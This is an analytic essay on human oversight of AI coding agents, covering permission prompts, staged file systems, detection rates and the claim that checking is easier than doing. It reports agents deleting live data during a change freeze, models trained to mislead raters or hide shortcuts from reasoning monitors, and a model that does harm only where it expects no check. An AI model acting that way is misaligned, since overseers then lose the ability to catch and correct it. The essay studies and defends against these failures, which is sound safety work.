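People who review an agent's finished work usually check some of it, but often not the part that is wrong. Permission prompts may lead to a similar mistake by focusing users on the wrong question. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, the user would see a request to run `make test`, but needs to decide whether the agent may wipe 1,206 live records. If so, low detection rates are partly caused by the harness, and better prompts could raise them.

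### What a harness can ask about

A harness can ask the user to approve a command, the command's effects, a plan, a standing rule or a finished result. Each requires different knowledge and hides different harms:

| The user approves | The user must know | Harm that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A command | What the command does in this particular project | Anything done by the scripts it starts |
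| Its effects | Which files, accounts and recipients matter | Errors inside a file that the user expected to change |
| A plan | What the task needs, and which steps are risky | A slip in carrying out a sensible step |
| A standing rule | The situations in which the rule will apply | A later action that fits the rule but not the task |
| A finished result | What a correct result looks like | Damage elsewhere, and losses that nobody can reverse |

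Before the September cleanup deleted 48,218 live files, a list of the files the script would delete could have exposed the danger. The plan and the script would both have looked sensible, and a review of the finished result would have come too late.

Lists of effects also miss some problems. The agent that wrote the club-fees function and ignored refunds changed only the file its user expected, so a list of changed files would have looked normal.

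### Why users reject more plans than commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. So people who approve nearly every command are still willing to object to an agent's work.

This doesn't show that reviewing plans catches more harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the plans were harmful, and people reject plans for many other reasons, such as preferring a different design. Asking for changes is also the normal way to improve a plan, whereas refusing a command usually interrupts the work.

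A plan also has many steps, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. A user with an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). The gap between the two rates could therefore arise even if people were no more critical of a step in a plan than of the same step at a prompt.

Even a higher detection rate for plans wouldn't prove better judgement, because rejecting more plans at random would also stop more of the harmful ones. If a user rejects a plan without identifying the harm, the revised plan might still contain it.

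Plan review probably helps most when the agent has misunderstood the goal or plans to do too much, and both were common in the 290 public reports. A user who wanted to archive old teaching materials can easily object to a plan to delete them. Plan review would miss a stray tilde, because it would appear only later, in the command.

The most relevant experiment on whether people find errors in plans involved writing tasks, not harmful actions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. Participants were generally worse at judging the flawed work than the sound work.

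Some participants also had to answer a question about the plan before giving their final judgement. One group identified an assumption behind a step, another considered what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a third did both. People accepted flawed work least often after the question about assumptions and most often after the "what if" question. Neither group differed reliably from people who got no question.

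Even that ranking is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, they estimated lower accuracy for the assumptions group than for the group with no question, the reverse of the unadjusted comparison. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so their preferences are a poor guide to which question works. Involving users in planning may not solve the problem either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which it did not lead users to trust the agent appropriately.

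### Standing rules and narrower permissions

A standing rule lets a user decide once, with time to think, instead of answering many prompts in the middle of other work. Such rules are common. Of the 21 agent products that Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 16 let users limit what the agent can reach and 14 let them write policies. But permissions tend to grow, because each "always allow" adds to them and these products don't systematically narrow them again.

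People are also reluctant to decide in advance. In Yan's experiment, the 35 people who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask". Their few "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to notice them, and their even fewer "allow" rules let 15 run. But participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and these made up 90% of the overreaching actions that ran in this group.

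The rules also saved little effort. These participants answered an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who approved every action. But five of the 18 actions fell outside the four kinds that the rules covered and ran automatically, so the rules themselves removed only about two prompts per person. The group was not reliably faster when the time spent setting the rules was included.

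People may be more willing to commit to a narrower rule. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and offers permissions limited to particular files, destinations and kinds of action. If an agent tries to search a sales folder for prices, an ordinary "always allow" would let it search anywhere from then on. With ConLeash, the user can allow searches in the sales folder only, and a later search of the home folder triggers a new prompt.

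Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and the ordinary permission prompt. They chose a lasting permission in 46% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13% with the ordinary prompt, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. These figures suggest that people are willing to set narrow rules, but they don't measure how often people refused harmful requests.

ConLeash's detection figures come from tests without live users. On 984 partly synthetic sequences of tool calls, with simulated consent, it caught 99.4% of the calls that needed a new prompt or a block, and let through 98.3% of those that didn't. Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions recorded by six developers. By the researchers' definition, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls crossed a boundary, and ConLeash flagged 278 of them.

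Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 6 of the 291 crossings. But it checks whether an action is dangerous, and many of the crossings may have been harmless, so the comparison mainly shows that the two tools check for different things.

With ConLeash, a person must also still answer each new prompt. About one call in five crossed a boundary, or five or six prompts per session. Most of these prompts would presumably be for harmless actions, so the low-prevalence effect and habituation could still lead people to miss the harmful ones.

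### Describing the effect instead of the command

An approval dialog can misstate what the agent will run, so even a user who reads it carefully can approve the wrong action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested having separate, trusted software write the dialog from the action itself instead of from the agent's description.

Their approvers were 15 language models, not people. The models caught 30% of harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the dialog based on the action. With the action-based dialog, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The improvement shows that the missing information was enough to cause most of the misses, at least for an approver that reads everything it is shown, which many human users don't do.

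The best evidence from real people, the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, is less dramatic. People who saw the user's original instructions and a full log along with the ordinary prompt approved fewer of the unsafe requests than people who saw only the prompt, but they still approved a third.

Asking about effects also makes a refusal more useful. If a user refuses an `rm` command, the agent may still delete the same files with a short Python program, because the refusal applied only to the command. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Similarly, a rule that protects a folder applies whichever command the agent uses.

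A harness often can't list a command's effects without running it, especially if the command starts a compiled program. One solution is to run the command but keep its changes away from the real files.

### Holding changes until the user commits them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that does this on Linux. It sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary files and works as follows:

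1. The agent runs a command. If the command only reads files, YoloFS normally passes it the contents of the real ones.
2. If the command creates, edits, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. This is called staging. The agent's later commands see the changed version, so work can continue as if the change were real.
3. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot of the staged files and gives the agent a list of what the command changed.
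4. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned attempt for the user.
5. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes. They can commit them, which applies them to the real files, discard them, or leave them staged for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Git offers something similar for a project's code, but it doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore. An agent can also delete Git's history, as happened in the September cleanup.

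Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on the eleven tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, had let the damage happen in ten of them without YoloFS, but with it, no damage reached the real files in any task. In eight of the eleven, the agent noticed the damage in the list of changes and undid it without being told to look for any. For example, when the "lint" tool deleted two source files, the agent reasoned that this was unusual for a style checker and restored the earlier snapshot. The model was the same with and without YoloFS, so the improvement came from seeing the effects and being able to reverse them.

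In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the changes and YoloFS held them for the user to review. In one, a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent detected the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deploying software. In the remaining two, a command replaced the project's settings, and the agent accepted the new ones as reasonable.

No people took part in this test, so we don't know whether a user would have refused those three changes. A deleted source folder is easy to spot in a short list, but a user would object to the new settings only if they knew that the old ones mattered. The test projects were also tiny. Building a large program can change thousands of files, and a user could easily miss a harmful change among them.

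YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, it needed an average of 0.4 approvals per task, with a 99% success rate, compared with 0.9 approvals and a 98% success rate for Claude Code alone. A script approved every prompt, so the figures measure how often a user would have to respond but don't show how well users would judge the requests.

A study of 12 people gives some reason for caution about that final review. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display of an agent's work helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

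Those participants relied largely on the agent's own account of its work, which can be wrong. In an earlier study by the same team, an agent ordering a pizza logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. A file system that directly records what was changed avoids this kind of error, so people may do better with its list of changes than with an agent's log. Nobody has yet compared the two.

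### What undoing cannot repair

Staging works only while the effects remain under the user's control. Once an agent has read a password and sent it to someone, restoring every file on the computer won't make the password secret again. The user can change the password, but can't undo whatever the recipient has already done with it. Other people may also act on messages, phone calls and public posts before the user finds out about them. A payment may be refundable, depending on the seller.

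A staging file system could have reversed at most one of the seven overreaching actions in Yan's simulated day, the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. Even that would have been reversible only if the file was on the user's own machine. The other actions were a phone call, two purchases, a public post, and the reading of bank transactions and private messages.

YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command can access a sensitive file, rather than relying on undoing. For example, if a command tries to read the private key for the user's servers, YoloFS pauses the command and asks about that specific file. The user can allow the access, refuse it, or save a rule for next time. If nobody answers, YoloFS refuses. Some online services could also offer a form of staging, such as by saving an agent's emails as drafts until the user sends them.

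Staging is best at repairing the harm that people already notice most, because a user can often recover a deleted file but can't take back a leaked one. Players of the scalex.dev game caught most of the obviously destructive commands but missed leaks much more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of practitioners were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other permissions, while almost all were more willing to let it read them.

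This is still useful if it frees users from approving every edit and deletion, so they can spend more time on the few requests that involve passwords, payments or other people. Those requests also need to show their effects clearly, because people often don't recognise a leak from the command alone.

### When every step looks reasonable

A user can approve a series of sensible steps and end up with an outcome they would have refused. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, explains this by distinguishing between tasks, operations and outcomes. The user sets a task in ordinary language, and the harness prompts them to approve individual operations. The harm lies in the combined outcome, which nobody asked the user to approve. A record could contain dozens of approvals without showing what the operations would lead to.

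For example, a user might let an agent search a folder, compress a file it finds there, and email an attachment. These are all ordinary office tasks, but together they could send a private file to a stranger.

Huang's main example, the Replit deletion, is weak evidence for this objection. The user had ordered a freeze on changes and no one challenged the agent's steps, so the problem was a lack of approvals rather than a series of them. Hossain and colleagues' experiment is more relevant because people approved fewer unsafe requests when they could also see the earlier steps.

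Reviewing staged changes partly answers the objection, since the user judges the combined effect on their files before any of it becomes permanent. Review doesn't help if a step has already sent an email. ConLeash addresses that case by tracking sensitive data from step to step, so that compressing a private file doesn't hide what it contains. In 141 of its simulated sequences, the agent broke a prohibition the user had set in advance. ConLeash blocked 86% of those involving one connected service and 74% of those involving several.

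Someone who approves each command may never see the overall outcome, but larger units of approval make details harder to see. A person reviewing a whole day's changes may miss one wrong line. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end. That might be a reasonable compromise, though the participants' preference isn't evidence that they would detect more problems that way.

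Huang is more interested in having users approve a desired end state before the work begins. Huang describes a Google DeepMind proposal to delegate tasks only when software can verify the outcome. This could work well for a program with a precise specification. It is harder to apply to open-ended tasks, because users often don't know exactly what they want at the start. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often changed their idea of a correct result while the agent was working.

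## The argument that detection falls as models become more capable

A clear prompt or a list of changed files helps only if the user can judge what it shows, and that may get harder as models improve. The argument that people will catch a smaller share of harmful actions has five premises:

1. Agents take on work that their users could not do or judge.
2. The errors that remain are rarer and less obvious.
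3. People attend less to rare errors.
4. Training that rewards approval favours errors that look right.
5. The volume of actions outgrows the hours people have to review them.

The argument doesn't need all five premises to be true. Rarity matters only if people respond to it, so the second premise depends partly on the third, but each of the others could lower the detection rate on its own.

### Work that users could not do or judge

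The best-known measure of how much agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people would take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an agent attempt the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this time measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent can run.

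The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. Growth used to be slower, as METR (2026) in January put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

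METR sets a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, so a long horizon doesn't show that agents do work no person could do. But few users have 27 hours to redo a task, and most lack the skills of METR's testers, who average about five years of relevant experience. A shop owner who couldn't write a booking system has little chance of noticing that the one an agent built stores customers' passwords unprotected.

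Agents do much worse on real work than these figures suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside two AI companies. After an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, agents at Google succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes, and agents at OpenAI did so on tasks of about 16 minutes. The benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of this gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task, while a company's own researchers know the project and would finish the same task sooner.

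Agents are also weaker on tasks where success is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, recent models reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

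These objections make it less likely that agents have become more capable than the experts who supervise them, but they are less reassuring about users who aren't experts. When an agent often fails at a task its user can't judge, the user has more errors to find, and if the task has no automatic check, nobody else is likely to find them.

A difficult task also doesn't necessarily make a harmful action hard to see. The stray `~/` that wiped a Mac user's home folder would have been as visible in an advanced research project as in a simple cleanup. The premise is most convincing for silent defects in finished work, but even there, checking the work is often easier than doing it.

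### Rarer errors that are harder to see

Newer agents make fewer errors on a fixed kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

But people give better agents harder work. A researcher who moved from the shorter tasks in March to tasks of four to eight hours in October would have seen the failure rate fall only from 77% to 65%, so errors would still have been common. The premise that agents take on harder work is therefore in tension with the premise that errors become rarer. Both can hold for the same user, but mostly for different kinds of error, with harmful commands becoming rare in routine work while failures remain common in ambitious projects.

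The best-known evidence that errors also become less obvious is a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks included addition, anagrams, and questions about geography and science, at many levels of difficulty. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Larger models with more training in following instructions got more answers right, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead. For several of these models, more than 60% of the responses that weren't correct were wrong answers rather than avoidance. Volunteers who judged the answers accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong ones as correct.

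An evasive answer warns the user that the model has not solved the problem, while a confident wrong answer gives no such warning. However, the models in that comparison are long obsolete, and a later test found a newer model more willing to admit uncertainty than an older one. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two small OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Models can therefore learn to signal uncertainty again if developers train them to, although declining to name a date is much easier than noticing a mistaken assumption in the middle of a long task.

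There is a more general reason to expect the remaining errors to be subtle. Developers find and fix the obvious ones first, because those are the ones they can see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and that a new model makes a tenth as many obvious errors but half as many subtle ones:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
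| Subtle errors | 20 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 76 | About 9 |
| Errors missed | 24 | About 9 |
| Detection rate | 76% | 51% |

The detection rate falls by a third even though users are as skilled and attentive as before. They also miss far fewer errors, so the lower rate partly reflects an improvement.

It is unclear how closely real agents follow this pattern. Consistent with it, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. But agents still make crude mistakes with file paths and quotation marks, as many of the 290 public reports show. A more capable model may also catch more of its own mistakes. When it had a list of the changes it had made, Claude Code undid hidden damage in eight of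 eleven tasks without being prompted to look for it.

### How much further rarity can lower detection

If the low-prevalence effect carries over from pictures to commands, a safer agent will have less watchful users.

There must be a limit to how much rarity reduces detection, however. Users will go a long time without seeing a harmful action whether one occurs in every 2,000 prompts or every 20,000, so their habits probably won't differ much between the two cases. Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in seven, so detection can't fall much further even if harmful actions become rarer.

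The effect could matter more in the review of finished work, where people still catch a fair share of errors. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants recognised 45% of silent defects, but they met a defect in one task out of three. If agents improve until only one task in a hundred contains a defect, reviewers' detection rate could fall well below 45%. Organisations could counteract this by planting known errors, as airports do with fake weapons, so the problem is easier to fix than a user's inability to judge the work.

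### What training for approval rewards

Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce outputs that would get high ratings, often using a second model in place of the raters. Training therefore discourages errors that raters spot and rewards those they overlook. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive.

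Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge models' work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The tasks were answering questions about long texts and solving programming problems, and each person had three to ten minutes per item. Training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to approve of the results. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs.

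Changes in the model's outputs explain this. On the questions, the trained model invented evidence or picked it selectively, and it argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming problems, its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests the evaluators thought of.

This is the most direct evidence for any of the five premises, since it measures how well people detect errors. But it shows the effect of training, not capability, because the models were no better at their tasks after training. The raters were also in a hurry, and a developer who gave them more time or better tools would reward fewer hidden errors.

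Later work found a related effect in the reasoning that many models write before answering. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reported that penalising signs of cheating in that reasoning can remove the signs without stopping the cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) described an accidental example from one training run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have overestimated its improvement.

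Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The premise therefore depends a good deal on what developers reward, and they can avoid some of the worst choices. They also rely less on approval than they once did. In coding and mathematics, training can use automatic checks, and looking convincing doesn't help a program pass a test. These checks change which errors survive but don't eliminate them. If the tests omit refunds, a program that ignores refunds earns full marks in training, and a user who relies on similar tests will accept it too.

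### More actions than anyone can review

A harmful action can go unnoticed because nobody looked at it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of shortfall as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much people achieve. The paper defines the gap for AI research inside companies, but the concept applies equally to one programmer with an agent. The gap can widen because the process needs more oversight or because people achieve less, and both can happen at once when agents replace staff who understood the work.

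The time needed to review an agent's actions can grow quickly. At the 16 seconds per decision that Hossain and colleagues measured, a person would need 89 hours, or more than two working weeks, to review 20,000 actions. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a user can receive several days' worth of work in one afternoon.

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, up 62% from September. Use at the 90th percentile more than doubled over the same month, to $23,000 a day. Spending is a rough proxy for the number of actions, because a longer or more expensive run may not contain more of them. Documented safety and alignment work at the company grew by 77% in the eight months from January to September. That is fast for a human workforce, but only some of that work can have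 been reviewing what agents did.

If a person must approve every action, the premise is almost a matter of arithmetic. But much of what an agent does needs no approval, such as listing a folder, and a user can review many staged file changes together. Chan and colleagues list several ways in which automation could narrow the gap:

- Agents can take over routine tasks, which leaves people more time for review.
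- Agents leave detailed logs, so their work can be easier to audit than a person's.
- Companies can monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept.
- More capable agents may make fewer errors, so that each action needs less oversight.

Chan and colleagues also point out that a company with the capacity for oversight may not use it. The company might spend the time it saves on building more capable models, or skip reviews because they cost money. As the volume of actions grows, people are very unlikely to keep reading them individually. Whether more harm then goes undetected depends on what replaces that reading, especially on how well automated checkers work.

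### The experiment that is missing

A direct test of the whole argument would give similar users the same tasks, vary only the capability of the model, and record what share of each model's harmful actions the users caught. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

The planted-harm trials can't show whether more capable models cause harm that is harder to notice. Anthropic's vendor chose the dangerous command, and Dissanayake and colleagues controlled which defects their agent produced. This made the results easier to interpret, but it meant that the researchers, rather than the model, determined how subtle the harm was.

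Jost and colleagues came closer by comparing the free and paid versions of Gemini, but they measured how secure the finished application was, not how many flaws the developers noticed. Wen and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and measured what people missed, but they compared models from two stages of training with about the same ability. Other experiments, in which weaker models oversee stronger ones, do vary capability but don't include a human user.

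The experiment may be missing partly because harmful actions are rare and researchers would need many of them from each model. Researchers could collect them more easily by using tasks known to provoke harm, such as the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt. They could record the harmful actions that a weak and a strong model take in those tasks, then mix both sets into ordinary sessions at the same rate. Since both sets would be equally common, any difference in detection would come from how the actions look.

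Chan and colleagues write that there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They propose that companies go back over past work to find out how effective oversight was, but they rate this as the most laborious of their oversight measures.

### Why a falling detection rate can go with less harm

Even if detection does fall, users may suffer less harm than before. The amount they fail to catch depends on three quantities:

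undetected harm = N × p × (1 − H)

Here N is the number of actions, p is the prevalence of harmful ones, and H is the detection rate. The argument predicts a lower H, but more capable models could also reduce p, and people will probably use them more, which raises N. An invented example shows how these changes interact:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
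| Detection rate | 40% | 10% |
| Undetected harmful actions per 1,000 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Number of actions | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Total harmful actions | 5 | 10 |
| Total undetected | 3 | 9 |

The newer agent is almost seven times safer per action, even though its user catches a much smaller share of the harm. The total still triples, from 3 to 9, because the user has the agent take twenty times as many actions. The total would have fallen if the number of actions had grown by a factor of less than about 6.7.

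Half of the increase would have happened even if the user had stayed as vigilant as before. At the earlier detection rate of 40%, the user would have missed 6 of the 10 harmful actions. The drop in detection added another 3. To keep the number missed at 3, as before, the user would have had to catch 70% instead of 40%, with much more to read.

A fall in detection also increases undetected harm the most where detection used to be good. If a user who catches 90% of harmful actions drops to 10%, misses rise ninefold, from 10% to 90%. But a user who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, already misses 86.4%, so catching nothing at all would raise undetected harm by only about 16%. For the typical person answering permission prompts, undetected harm therefore depends much more on how often the agent proposes harm and how many actions it takes than on a further loss of attention.

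The formula's main weakness is that it counts every harmful action equally. Getting twenty times as much work done easily outweighs nine overwritten scratch files, but it may not outweigh the deletion of a company database. If users give more capable agents wider access, each undetected action could do more damage, and the total loss could rise even when the number of undetected actions falls.

### When the model expects no scrutiny

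The calculation also assumes that a harmful action is equally likely whether or not anyone is watching. This is reasonable for mistakes, since an agent that confuses two folders will confuse them with or without a reviewer. The assumption fails if a model chooses to do harm when it expects that no one is watching.

Suppose reviewers check 90% of an agent's actions and catch every harmful one they see. If ten harmful actions occur at random, the reviewers will catch about nine. If the model can predict which actions nobody will check and places all ten there, the reviewers will catch none, even though they are as skilled and careful as before. A trial that plants harmful actions at random would still give them a detection rate of 90%.

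A more capable model is likely to be better at predicting which of its actions will be checked, which makes this problem worse in a way the five premises don't cover. A fall in observed harm could then mean either that the model does less harm or that it does the same amount where nobody looks.

Review still has some value against such a model. If the model avoids harm wherever it expects a check, checks prevent harm even when they catch nothing, so reviewers should concentrate on the actions that could do the most damage. They can also make their checks unpredictable, so that the model can't tell which actions people will review and can't limit its harm to the others. The ordinary calculation then applies again.

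The lack of clear cases so far suggests that deliberate harm of this kind is rare. But this is weaker evidence than a lack of clear cases would be for mistakes, because observers would be least likely to notice deliberate harm.

### Safety that rests on limited ability

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that these capabilities are stronger than it believes, that they could change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

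Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

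The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Their judgement also concerns catastrophic harm inside an AI company, not smaller harms such as deleting a user's files. It is still directly relevant to the argument about detection. If the risk is low because overseers would catch harmful actions, it could stay low as models improve, as long as the overseers keep up. But if models just can't yet do much harm unnoticed, that reason for confidence weakens with each stronger model.

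That margin may already be shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more non-public data to assess a different danger, the automation of AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

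## The reply that checking is easier than doing

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. Someone who gives up on a sudoku can still check a finished grid in a minute. If most of agents' work is like this, users could still judge the work of agents far more capable than themselves. This is the main reason for optimism about human oversight.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives another example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Wei doesn't think every task is easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. People can also make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases, which takes effort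 once and then speeds up every later check.

### How strong the claim is

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Leike wanted AI to do much of that research while people evaluated it, which is feasible only if evaluating the research takes much less effort than doing it.

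Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them only 77% of the time.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would still agree on about 63% of them (0.25² + 0.75² ≈ 0.63), because both would reject most papers. Two committees can also agree because they overlooked the same flaw. The reviews clearly contain some information about quality, but the agreement rate doesn't show how many bad papers get through.

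Leike also gives exceptions. Shoppers can compare smartphones fairly well, but they need expensive laboratory equipment to tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what's on its label, and the market is often full of poor supplements.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, made the boldest version of the claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was replying to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify AI systems' contributions to alignment research. Christiano offered little argument for the claim and added that it wasn't central to his plans.

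All these comparisons are between a person checking and a person doing the work, but agents work much faster than people. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus points out that AI can now generate a full research paper in minutes, while reviewers still spend hours on each submission. Twelve hours of review is short compared with 1,000 hours of writing, but it is 72 times as long as ten minutes of computing. Checking can therefore be much easier than doing the work yourself and still limit how much work people can oversee.

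### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that checking is usually hard. He starts with ordinary goods in his house, such as a keyboard, a chair and a refrigerator. He expects that if he researched one of them thoroughly, he would usually find it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen can make someone hold their neck at an awkward angle, and when the neck hurts later, it takes some thought to trace the pain to the screen. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects people who delegate work to AI to have the same problem, because they won't know what to look for.

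A commenter on the essay replies that Wentworth is attacking a different claim. Hidden faults in a chair show that checking it is hard, but not that building a better one from scratch would be easier.

Both can be right, but the detection rate depends on how hard checking is in absolute terms. Suppose checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task. If an agent finishes a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, a proper check would take 2.7 hours, and a user who spends ten minutes on it may miss a lot.

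Wentworth also argues that a single property can cause trouble if it is both essential and hard to check. In Wei's Instagram example, a visitor can see that the photos load but can't tell whether the site is secure.

### Confirming a flaw and ruling out flaws

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "verification" to mean both confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out and establishing that no flaw exists.

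Confirming a flaw is often easy. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs, but if another model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is one.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, only 1 of 12 participants fixed the function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. If a colleague had suggested the right test, any of them could have seen the wrong answer within a minute. Without that hint, a participant might have one class end at 10:00 and try random start times between 9:00 and 11:00 for the next, which would land on exactly 10:00 about once in 120 tries. Even a thousand correct results would not prove that the function had no other flaws.

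Leike supports the general principle that checking is easier than doing by noting that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. NP is roughly the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and P ≠ NP means that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. But NP includes only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so we can't infer from P ≠ NP how many everyday tasks are easy to check.

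Suppose a school must make 30 yes-or-no choices for its timetable, subject to a list of rules. If someone proposes a timetable, a computer can check it against every rule almost instantly. To show that no timetable works, the school may have to rule out more than a billion combinations (2³⁰). Clever methods can skip most of them, but no known method always produces a short proof that no timetable works.

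In most of the experiments where people did badly, they had to look for flaws without help. A user who approves a command is likewise in effect judging that nothing is wrong with it, without anyone having pointed out the suspicious part. The low detection rates are therefore compatible with Leike's principle. They suggest that people need help finding flaws, for instance from AI critics. But when a critic reports no flaw, the user still has the harder task of judging whether anything is wrong.

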